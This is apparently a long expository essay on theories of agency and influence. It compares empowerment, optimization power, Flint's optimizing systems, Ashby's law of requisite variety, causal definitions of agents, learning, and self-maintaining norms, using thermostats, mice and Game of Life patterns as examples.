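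Mathematically, an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so the two can swap roles. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob, in which each player is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more different bets she can make, which raises her empowerment and therefore Bob's plasticity, the degree to which his play can depend on hers.

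They also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period. The information flowing from actions to observations plus the information flowing back equals the total information the two sequences share. Over n steps, this total can't exceed n × log₂ of the number of possible actions or possible observations, whichever is smaller. For a machine with two possible actions and two possible readings, for example, the two flows can add up to at most one bit per step.

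One example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, a coin toss determines whether the light is on and the lever does nothing, so the mouse has much to learn but can't control the light. At the right end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing it didn't cause. In the rooms between, the light depends on both the lever and chance, to varying degrees.

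The trade-off concerns a particular agent behaving in a particular way, not the maximum over everything the agent could do, which is very different. It therefore doesn't imply that powerful agents must be unresponsive. If a machine follows a fixed rule, anyone who knows the rule and the past observations already knows its next action, so the action adds no information about what comes next. By this measure, an air conditioner that reliably keeps a room at 22 degrees has zero empowerment, even though the room would be much hotter without it.

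Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, obtained this result in a toy world with two states and two actions. An agent optimised for plasticity had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, while the policy with the most empowerment acted partly at random. In a larger world, the agent optimised for plasticity chose a room where every move landed it somewhere random over an orderly room. The trade-off limits how much information can flow each way, but a system can control its surroundings very well without sending much information into them. The definition has to keep the maximum over policies to measure a capacity.

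Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This would exclude the supernova, because a star makes no further observations after it explodes. It would include the air conditioner, if we consider the other rules it could follow.

### Late, trivial and undiscoverable options

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe it. If a person founds a city and dies before anyone settles there, their influence on the settlers therefore adds nothing to their empowerment. This restriction makes sense for a robot that has to estimate its own empowerment, but not for a theory about who shapes the future. Such a theory can replace the agent's sensor readings with whatever part of the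 later world one cares about, such as the state of a valley in fifty years. By that measure, a supernova also has some influence, but at most one bit if it can only explode or not explode.

Empowerment depends on the horizon as much as on the sensors. Over a single step, a prisoner in the middle of a small cell has as much empowerment as someone in an open field. Over a hundred steps in the ten-by-ten maze, an agent can reach every square from every other, so every position has the same 6.6 bits and the measure can't show which is better. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one place to another. They recommend limiting what an agent can sense and do, but leave open how to choose the limits. A long horizon is clearly the right one for measuring influence over the future, and the prisoner's disadvantage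 appears only over hours or years.

A more serious objection is that a count treats all differences alike. An officer who can launch a nuclear missile or refrain has one bit, while the air conditioner in his office has four. POWER with random goals also ranks the air conditioner higher, by 0.94 to 0.67. Choosing which differences to count can change this result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor records only whether a distant city is still standing, the officer has one bit and the air conditioner has none. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about what is important that can't be made by counting.

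Empowerment counts options that a system would never use. Salge and colleagues assume a controller that is free to choose any action, however the system actually behaves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to people who work alongside a robot, and describes the policy that achieves the maximum as a way to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. *Active Inference* (2026) notes that empowerment shrinks once an agent selects its actions to serve an objective, because fewer patterns of action remain available. Even so, a measure of capacity should include what a system is able but unwilling to do. For example, an honest cashier could still take the money, and an employer who wants to know how much depends on her should count that option.

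Counting futures that a system couldn't discover how to reach is harder to defend. *Active Inference* distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Locke's man has more subjective than objective empowerment, since he wrongly thinks he could leave. A burglar facing a safe with a million possible codes is able to enter the right one, but he doesn't know which it is. If he has a single attempt, his choice of code makes almost no difference to the chance that the safe opens. Calculating empowerment by averaging over what the agent doesn't know gives the same result, and Salge and colleagues report a proof that such averaging can never raise an agent's empowerment.

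Averaging doesn't help if the agent has all the information but can't work out what to do with it. A beginner at chess sees the same board as a grandmaster and can make the same moves, so both have the same empowerment over the next position. Abel and colleagues allow for such limits by taking the maximum only over policies that fit the agent's memory and computing power. But a policy that plays like a grandmaster might fit within the beginner's limits even if he would need years of practice to learn it.

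## Steering towards a target

A beginner at chess has the same legal moves available as a grandmaster, but the grandmaster keeps reaching winning positions. The grandmaster is better at steering, which is influence that brings the world into a target from many starting points and despite disturbances. A target is a small subset of the possible outcomes, such as the positions in which White has won. Steering takes more than having many options. A robot vacuum that moves at random can reach every tile that a vacuum with a map can reach, so it has as many possible futures, but it may miss a dirty corner for hours.

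### Optimization power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how small a target a system has hit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of outcomes, which represents what the system prefers, and a measure of how much of the space of outcomes each one takes up. If the system achieves outcome x, then:

optimization power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as x).

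Suppose that without an air conditioner, a room would be equally likely to end up in any of 16 temperature bands, each one degree wide. The air conditioner keeps the room in the highest-ranked band, around 22 degrees. Only one band in 16 is that good, so the machine scores log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If it missed by one band, and too warm were as bad as too cold, three bands would rank at least as high as the result, and the score would drop to log₂(16/3), or about 2.4 bits.

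Suppose a floor has 100 tiles, each of which would independently be dirty with probability one half if nobody cleaned it. The chance that every tile would be clean is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so a vacuum that leaves the whole floor clean scores 100 bits. If it leaves one tile dirty, it scores 93.3 bits, because 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements have at most one dirty tile.

A head of state decides between war and peace, which would otherwise have been equally likely. She gets the outcome she prefers and scores 1 bit.

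Like empowerment, optimization power doesn't measure importance. A ranking shows that peace is better than war but not by how much, and a clean floor scores more bits only because it consists of many separate successes. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who knows the value of each outcome could score a plan by how few other plans have an equally high expected value. But this score also depends on the share of alternatives that do as well, so a very good plan for cleaning a floor could still outscore a fairly good plan for preventing a war.

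The number of bits also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If someone divides the same floor into 25 larger tiles and takes each to be dirty with probability one half, a clean floor scores 25 bits instead of 100. Or suppose peace leaves a city's 1,000 buildings standing and war destroys them all. If someone counts every combination of standing and ruined buildings as one outcome, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is as good as peace, which gives the head of state 1,000 bits. Someone who uses the probabilities will still give her 1 bit, since the buildings stand or fall together. Yudkowsky allows for both counting and probabilities. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott (2023) asks whether optimisation could have a universal scale, as information does. These cases suggest that people would first have to agree on a ranking and a set of probabilities.

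Another difficulty is deciding what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a second air conditioner starts whenever the first one fails. The room would be at 22 degrees with or without the first machine, so that machine scores zero if the probabilities describe what happens in its absence. The two air conditioners together still score 4 bits. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, makes the general point in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that a system can be optimizing for a goal that would have been achieved just as well without it.

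One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with bits of optimization in a single domain. The objection is a problem for a measure of intelligence, but much less of one for a measure of influence, because a rich person can steer more of the world than an equally clever poor person.

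### Targets chosen afterwards

If we choose the ranking after seeing the outcome, anything can score highly. Thirty coin flips always produce a sequence that had about a one-in-a-billion chance. If we then call that sequence the coin's goal, the coin scores 30 bits.

Yudkowsky replies that mentioning a goal should make the full description of events shorter, even counting the description of the goal itself. Specifying which sequence the coin "wanted" takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the flips, so the total is no shorter. But "the vacuum leaves the floor clean" is a short description that replaces 100 separate facts about tiles.

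Even a goal that shortens the description may be unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. Yudkowsky thinks goals help explain a system when people can predict a narrow final outcome, even though they can disturb the system and can't predict its intermediate steps in detail. He concedes that this depends on who is predicting, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human as people predict the parts of a machine.

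An improbable success isn't always evidence of an optimizer, either. Another commenter imagines knowing in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimizer was present, although chance does that well only one time in 1,024.

### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's alternative is to disturb the system and see whether it still reaches the same place. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting states into a small target set, and keeps doing so despite perturbations.

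To apply the definition, we first draw a boundary around everything involved, so that the system is physically closed. For a group of people building a house, this includes the builders, their food and beds, a power source, the materials and the blueprint. We then identify the target set, here the states with a house that matches the blueprint, and the *basin of attraction*, which is the set of starting states that lead there. The target has to be small compared with the basin. Finally, we perturb the system while it is running. For example, if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put up new ones in the morning.

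Most physical systems fail this test. If someone moves one of several balls bouncing around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there.

Most computer programs fail too, but Flint describes one that passes. It looks for the square root of two by repeatedly changing an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error. Some starting numbers don't work, although Flint says that any number will. An estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, an estimate of 0 never changes, and with the step size in his code, an estimate of 100 leads to larger and larger numbers. The basin contains the numbers from just above 0 to about 15.8, and some others, so it is still far larger than the target, which is a single number.

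The definition also covers a ball in a bowl, an air conditioner and a tree.

| System | Basin of attraction | Target | It recovers from | It fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball anywhere inside the rim | Ball at rest at the bottom | A push | A push over the rim |
| Air conditioner, room and power supply | Any temperature the machine can cope with | About 22 degrees | An open window for ten minutes | A cut wire |
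| Tree, soil and air | Anything from a seed to a large tree | A tree of maximum size | The loss of branches, or even of the trunk | The loss of its soil |
| Builders and building site | Any arrangement of healthy builders and usable materials | A house that matches the blueprint | The loss of some walls | The destruction of the materials |

Flint compares such systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can survive, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far one can separate the optimizing part from the part it optimizes. An air conditioner is clearly separate from the air it cools, and like other dualistic systems it copes well with changes to the room but badly with changes to its own circuits. A tree has no such division. Flint argues that it would be wrong to single out the DNA as the optimizer, because DNA does nothing without the rest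 of the cell and the tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target. Changing a number in the air conditioner's memory is enough, but nobody can make a ball roll to the side of the bowl with such a small change.

A review of Flint's essay points out that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. A perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, and the definition already covers every starting point in the basin. Perturbing a system is still the practical way to find out how large its basin is.

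### Attractors, bottle caps and entropy

In the mathematics of how systems change over time, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system evolves. Flint's optimizing systems are very close to systems with attractors, which are very common. For example, a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom. If that makes it an optimizing system, the term may seem too broad to be of much use in explaining agency.

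Flint accepts that the ball counts, but only as a weak case. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system also get past a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint sees no sharp line in the long series of systems between the ball alone and a very capable robot. *Defining optimization* also accepts that attractors represent optimizers, but treats agents as the more interesting class.

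The reviewer finds this too permissive. By Flint's definition, bacteria are optimizing for infection and runaway global warming is optimizing for a higher temperature, yet pandemics, warming and dangerous AI require very different solutions. The reviewer would add learning to the definition of an agent. For anyone interested only in influence, it seems better to include the ball, because it brings about the same result from many starting points. This can still count as a very small amount of steering under the theory.

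Filan introduced the bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a small part of the space the water could occupy. Flint excludes it because the water starts in the target and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target. If a water molecule is placed outside the bottle, nothing brings it back. A locked vault doesn't bring back stolen gold either, but a guard who chases thieves and returns the gold has a larger basin.

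Requiring a small target also excludes the supernova, at least when it destroys life. A nearby explosion could leave a planet lifeless from a wide range of starting states, but "lifeless" is an enormous target because there are vastly more ways to arrange a planet's atoms without life than with it. This requirement therefore improves on the size of an effect and its insensitivity to circumstances, neither of which could exclude the supernova. A star before it explodes is more like the ball, since its core expands and cools if it gets too hot.

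The second law of thermodynamics seems to conflict with the idea of an optimizing system. A closed system tends towards disorder, so a sealed building site will eventually contain only gas. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time T. He also considers the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum entropy. It isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because almost all possible states are close to maximum entropy.

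A deadline doesn't entirely solve the problem. Even as the builders make progress, the entropy of the sealed site increases, so the site with a finished house has more possible microscopic arrangements than the site they started with. Counted by the position of every atom, the target isn't small. Yudkowsky has a better answer. He imagines a switch, in a position nobody knows, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law requires at least one bit of entropy to go elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon. In the same way, builders make the positions of the bricks more orderly and the surrounding air less so.

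Whether a target is small depends on the variables used to describe the outcome. Steering also requires very little energy in theory. At room temperature, the thermodynamic minimum for the vacuum's 100 bits is less than a billionth of a billionth of a joule, so nearly all the energy a vacuum uses goes into activity that isn't physically necessary for a clean floor.

### Exact examples in the Game of Life

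One can test these ideas exactly in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, use it because its rules are simple and don't mark out in advance which cells are an agent and which are its environment. They treat an agent as a finite pattern p of live cells, and its environment as a context c, which is the board into which one inserts p. Their definition is:

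p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board that starts with p inserted into c eventually reaches a state in P.

P is the target, and C contains the variation that the pattern has to cope with. A pattern seems more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller.

A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the board. Like a satellite, it doesn't return to its old path after something deflects it. An eater is a pattern that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. Suppose C contains boards with nothing but gliders on a path the eater can handle, and P is the board with only the eater left. Then the eater is robust for P within C. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to a ball in a valley.

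A block is a square of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so the block never changes. If one cell is deleted, it still has three live neighbours and comes back to life at the next step. But if a live cell is added that touches the block at a corner, the block turns into a different stable shape with five cells. Krakovna and Kumar compare the block to a bottle cap and don't count it as an optimizing system, since most perturbations that overlap with it will probably destroy it. But its basin, though very small, is larger than its target, so it is better to call it a very weak optimizing system.

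Their definition also allows trivial targets. If P is the set of all boards that contain a given pattern in its starting position, every starting board already belongs to P, so the pattern achieves its target immediately in every context. Requiring the board to remain in P from some point on doesn't prevent this unless the size of P is also limited, because one could add to P every state that its boards will ever lead to.

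Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure that size. One could count the states in P, or take the average number of live cells across them. One could also use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of P. Counting and complexity can give very different results. On a finite board, "an even number of live cells" has a short description but covers half of all states, while a single random-looking arrangement needs a long description. The trivial targets above contain too many states, and the coin's sequence needs too long a description, so a reasonable target should probably contain few states and have a short description. That doesn't set a threshold, and it may be better to report the sizes than to look for one.

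Krakovna and Kumar also corrected one of their own examples. They had counted the empty board as an optimizing system because one or two live cells on their own die at the next step, leaving it empty again. They then noticed that the empty space around any finite pattern does the same, which would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. A commenter compares this to two distant planets about to collide while people on Earth go about their business. The universe as a whole moves predictably towards the collision, but the people have nothing to do with it. The commenter would treat the planets and the Earth as separate systems as long as neither can affect the other. This seems right, and it means the closed system shouldn't include parts that make no difference to the target.

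### How much variety steering requires

A system can't steer unless it can respond differently to different disturbances. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes a game in which a disturbance picks a row of a table and then a regulator, which knows the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. For an air conditioner that can also heat, the table might look like this:

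| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Very cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Very hot | Hot | Comfortable |

If the machine always does the same thing, three kinds of weather lead to three different outcomes. If it can heat, cool or do nothing, it can always keep the room comfortable. If it can only cool or do nothing, the room will be cold whenever the weather is.

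Ashby's *law of requisite variety* says that if no outcome appears twice in the same column, a table with r rows and c columns must leave at least r/c different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so it can be the result for at most c rows. One of Ashby's examples has nine disturbances and three responses, so there are at least three outcomes however well the regulator plays. In logarithms this becomes:

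V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

The law connects the number of futures a system can choose among to its ability to steer. For example, the air conditioner with 15 half-degree steps has 16 possible results, one degree apart, which is exactly enough to bring 16 starting temperatures, also one degree apart, to the same final temperature. The machine needs 4 bits of choice to remove the 4 bits of uncertainty about the starting temperature.

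Having the choices isn't sufficient, however. Ashby also proves a version of the law with entropies, which one can write as:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response).

Here, I is mutual information, as before. The formula assumes that under any fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. A machine that heats and cools at random has plenty of variety, so it chooses among futures. But it doesn't steer, because its responses carry no information about the weather and so can't reduce the uncertainty about the outcome at all.

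Ashby applies this to an air-conditioned room. If someone inside can tell from the temperature that it is getting hot outside, the air conditioner isn't working well. If it worked perfectly and the blinds were closed, nobody inside could learn anything about the weather. Successful steering can therefore look like nothing happening, as with the guard in front of the vault.

Passive protection reduces how much variety a regulator needs. A tortoise relies on its shell, while a fencer without armour has to watch an opponent and parry each attack. Ashby's law accounts for this by subtracting a further log k from the minimum when each outcome can appear k times in a column. If thick walls reduce 16 kinds of weather to four groups, each with a single effect on the room, the air conditioner needs only four responses instead of 16.

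*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article by Heylighen and Joslyn, uses the bacterium to show a limit of the principle. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment. Ashby's theorem is about how outcomes can be arranged in a table and, as he points out, doesn't depend on experiment, so the bacterium doesn't refute it. But the example shows that the theorem's assumptions often fail outside the table, since the same action can deal with many different dangers, and a bacterium can repeat its two actions until it reaches a better place. We therefore can't use the law to work out how many buttons or limbs a system needs unless we also describe the disturbances and what each response does to them.

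### The air conditioner does steer

An air conditioner passes all these tests. It brings a room into a narrow band of temperatures from many starting points, corrects for open windows and hot afternoons, and responds differently depending on the disturbance it has to cancel. We can also predict much of what it does from the short description "It keeps the room at 22 degrees". We can't exclude it by requiring more bits, because the vacuum on its 100 tiles would then rank above the head of state.

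A person who wants a cool room can get one more reliably than the machine can. If the power fails, she can open a window, start a generator or spend the night at a friend's house. She can also take up quite different targets, while the machine can only move to another temperature. But her advantage in keeping one room cool is a matter of degree, so steering alone doesn't separate her from the machine. An engineer could narrow the gap by adding a battery and a second compressor, which would make the air conditioner better at reaching its target without giving it any more influence over what the district will look like in fifty years.

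## Acting because of the consequences

A battery and a second compressor would protect the air conditioner against a power cut or a broken part, but not against a wiring mistake. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the signal that used to cool the room now heats it. When the room reaches 24 degrees, the machine sends its "cool" signal and the room gets warmer. This takes the room further from the target temperature, so the machine keeps sending the signal and the room keeps heating up until somebody unplugs the machine. A person whose remote control had its buttons swapped would make the same mistake once or twice and then press the other button.

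Many researchers consider this difference more important than how well a system steers. In their view, an agent does things because of what those things bring about. The air conditioner's signal usually cools the room, but the machine would send the signal even if the room stayed warm. It lacks adaptation, which is a change in how a system behaves because the consequences of its behaviour have changed. Feedback isn't enough for adaptation. Even the rewired machine responds to the temperature it helped produce, but its rule for responding stays the same.

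### Adding the rules to the picture

MacDermott and colleagues explain adaptation with the example of Mr Jones, who can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off. An ordinary causal graph of his garden has an arrow from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The graph would look the same if a timer turned on the sprinkler, so it doesn't show whether anyone waters the grass to make it green.

A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for the rule that generates each variable. The sprinkler's extra node is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's extra node is how the grass responds to different amounts of water. One can then intervene on the rules as well as on the variables. If someone replaces the lawn with a variety that needs little water, Mr Jones waters it less, so there is an arrow from the grass's rule to his policy:

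how the grass responds to water → watering policy → sprinkler → greenness of the grass

A causal diagram of the timer has no arrow from the effects of watering to the watering policy, because the timer would keep watering even if someone paved over the garden.

That arrow seems to run backwards, since the effects of watering help determine whether watering happens. MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality", but nothing travels back in time. Mr Jones learns how the grass responds and then decides whether to water it, so he can adapt only if he has a chance to find out. If someone replaces the lawn overnight without telling him, he will water it as usual in the morning, but that doesn't show he is indifferent to the grass. A fair test of adaptation therefore requires a lasting change that the system can discover.

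### What *Discovering Agents* defines and proves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes things that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

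Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

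If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If q drops to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. It will also go left if q stays at 0.9 but p drops to 0.25, so that it usually slides the wrong way. Its policy therefore depends on both where the cheese tends to be and how the ice behaves.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish goals from means by cutting connections. If the mouse has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, yet the mouse still responds to where the cheese is, so the cheese is its goal. They also cut the connection between the mouse's choice and its movement, after which the mouse has no reason to respond to anything. This test excludes things that change with their surroundings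 for no purpose, such as a wooden door that sticks when the climate gets wetter. The door would stick just as much if sticking had no effect on who could come in.

Given certain assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments provably identifies every decision, every goal and which of them belong to the same agent. The most demanding assumption is that agents always respond to a change with the best available policy. Experimenters must also be able to give any variable any rule they like, and different agents can't share a goal. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also mistake other things for decisions.

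The theorem is about ideal agents, but real mice make mistakes. The procedure also goes wrong in some realistic cases. For example, if a robot assistant wants only what its owner wants, the procedure treats the robot and owner as a single agent.

Still, unlike measures of influence, the definition distinguishes directed influence from side effects. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a system that recommends content and is trained to get as many clicks as possible, where a model of the user predicts the clicks. They conclude that the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way if developers build the model from data about past users, as they commonly do. Although the system's reward depends on predicted clicks and not real ones, the model would change if people began to react differently to what they were shown, and so would the recommendations that the system learned to make.

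### Including the designer

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that its heater starts to cool the room. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The finished system carries on as before if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those new effects would have produced a different system. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

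Including this process is a problem because almost anything people make or choose then becomes part of an agent. If a plumber picked the rock to block the pipe, he would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock pass the test together. But only the plumber adapts. Similarly, the designer's foresight explains why the air conditioner cools rooms, but it doesn't help the machine adapt to a new situation once installed.

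Whether a system counts as acting because of the consequences also depends on the timescale. MacDermott and colleagues mention Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. When the weather turns cold, a person can put on a coat within a minute, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. A single air conditioner never adapts, but a line of them does over several years, because the manufacturer will correct a model that heats rooms by mistake.

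An engineer could make an air conditioner pass the rewiring test with a few lines of code that reverse its signals whenever the temperature has moved away from the target for ten minutes. If someone swaps the wires, the room gets warmer for ten minutes and then cools down. The machine would also reverse its signals by mistake on days too hot for it to cope with. It passes the test that the ordinary machine fails, but it has hardly any more influence over the future of the district, and most people would just call it a slightly better air conditioner. Because adapting to one kind of change is easy, the test is much more informative if the results include which changes a system can adapt to.

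### Learning

Räz (2016) sets a higher standard in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that an agent must control what it does and can acquire this control only by learning, so on his view nobody is an agent at birth.

He compares several programs in a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. One program learns. It starts with a weight of 1 on each response to each arrow, and picks responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. Every success adds 1 to the weight of the response that led to it. If we ignore forgetting, the program repeats a response with probability 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten. After 250 rounds, the attacker starts showing arrows that point opposite to the way it then moves.

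| Program | Success before the change | Success after the change | Räz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the response that was correct at first | 100% | 0% | Not an agent |
| Responds at random | 50% | 50% | Not an agent |
| Learns from rewards | Over 90% in one version | Under 10%, then back to its old level | At most a rudimentary agent |
| Keeps a response that works and switches after a failure | 100% after at most one mistake per arrow | 100% after one mistake per arrow | Not an agent |

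The program that switches after a failure copes best with the change, and it works much like the self-reversing air conditioner. Räz denies that this program is an agent, on the grounds that its designers anticipated what would happen and fixed its response to every possible history. But this doesn't clearly distinguish it from the program that learns. Räz acknowledges that the designers also fixed the rule by which the learning program updates its weights. In principle, one could list that program's probabilities for every possible history too.

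Räz's practical argument is stronger. In another task, a program has to find its way to a goal on a grid of 54 cells, some of which are walls. If any cell except the start and the goal could be a wall, there would be 2⁵² possible grids, about 4.5 quadrillion, so nobody could store a route for each one. On the grid he describes, a learning program needs only 184 weights, one for each of four directions at 46 positions. Its routes take several hundred steps at first and about 15 by the end, and the shortest possible route takes 14. A designer can anticipate a pair of swapped wires, but not everything that might happen to a system over fifty years. A system that has to keep steering for that long will probably have to learn, whether or not learning is part of the definition of agency.

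### Rules that change and models of outcomes

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system works inside, because they think behaviour alone can be misleading. They sort systems into three classes by how an input I becomes an output R. Leaving out random noise, the classes are:

| Class | Formula | What the system does |
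|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) · I(t) | Passes on its input, scaled up or down, and remembers nothing |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] | Transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which can make use of memory |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | Changes its rule after each output |

They argue that every agent must be in Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent. They put reflexes and simple on/off thermostats in Class I, and feedback thermostats in Class II. Biological neural networks are in Class III. So is a modified memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, if it also adjusts its own sensitivity to its recent activity.

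Putting any real thermostat in Class I is odd. Apart from noise, one should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, but one can't tell from an air conditioner being on whether the room is at 24 degrees or 30. The "thermostat" that Kagan and colleagues simulate switches on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it is more like a timer. A real thermostat fits better in Class II. If it starts the air conditioner at 23 degrees and stops it at 21, it needs some memory, because what it does at 22 degrees depends on whether the air conditioner is already running.

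The boundary between Class II and Class III depends partly on how one describes the system. We can say that the self-reversing air conditioner changes its rule, or that it follows one fixed rule and stores which way round the wires are. Any Class III system can be redescribed in the same way, with T as part of its memory and G as part of a larger fixed rule. Class III also doesn't guarantee adaptation in the earlier sense. The modified memristor changes its rule because of its own activity, not because of what that activity does to the world. If its output began to have different effects elsewhere in a machine, the memristor would not respond to the difference unless those effects came back as input.

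Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build directly on the definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed. A system has *functional agency* if it can:

- generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment;
- represent how its actions are related to outcomes;
- adapt when this relation changes, so that it does at least as well as before.

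A thermostat meets only the simplest form of the requirement about actions, so it has no functional agency. A robotic gripper that learns to compensate when one of its fingers becomes less responsive meets all three requirements. Humans meet them to a higher degree because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and can abandon a whole strategy.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives models of outcomes a similar role. It is about the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, which involves modelling the world, comparing the consequences of possible actions and choosing the best one. It contrasts this with the "simple reflex agents" of AI textbooks, such as thermostats. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the thermostat only partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its switching but no outcome changes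 how it behaves the next time. The paper's reason for excluding the thermostat is instead that it only compares the temperature with its setting and never assesses how significant a situation is.

### Norms of one's own

Functional agency requires a system to find its own means, but someone else can supply the goal. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) rules this out by requiring a system to define itself as an individual, to be the source of its actions, and to regulate them by norms of its own. These norms can come from the need to stay alive, or from self-sustaining psychological and cultural ways of life.

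Each requirement excludes some cases. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container sets its boundaries. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother is the source of the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three requirements, because it builds and repairs itself, drives its own swimming, and stays alive by doing so.

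An agent can be the source of an action without supplying the energy for it. When a bird glides, the wind carries it, and it steers with slight movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it obey the same physics for most of the way down, but only the diver caused the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent can sometimes change the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. This agrees with the distinction between influence and activity, since the bird influences its path far more than its energy use would suggest.

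The air conditioner doesn't qualify as an agent because it isn't an individual in its own right and doesn't follow norms of its own. People decided that a compressor, a sensor and a plastic case make up one thing, and they set its target of 22 degrees. If the room reaches 30 degrees, the machine is unharmed, whereas a bacterium that can't find food eventually falls apart. A star doesn't qualify either, because it can't succeed or fail at obeying the laws of physics. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) generalizes the contrast by saying that agents have actions in place of events, norms in place of laws, and goals in place of equilibria.

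These requirements don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine that maintained itself in the right way could qualify. But they would include a bacterium and exclude a machine that ran a whole country on someone else's orders, if the machine had no norms of its own, however well it learned from its mistakes. That may be the right result for a biologist who wants to know how anything came to act on its own behalf, but it would be little help in predicting what happened to the country.

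### A blind process that reshapes a planet

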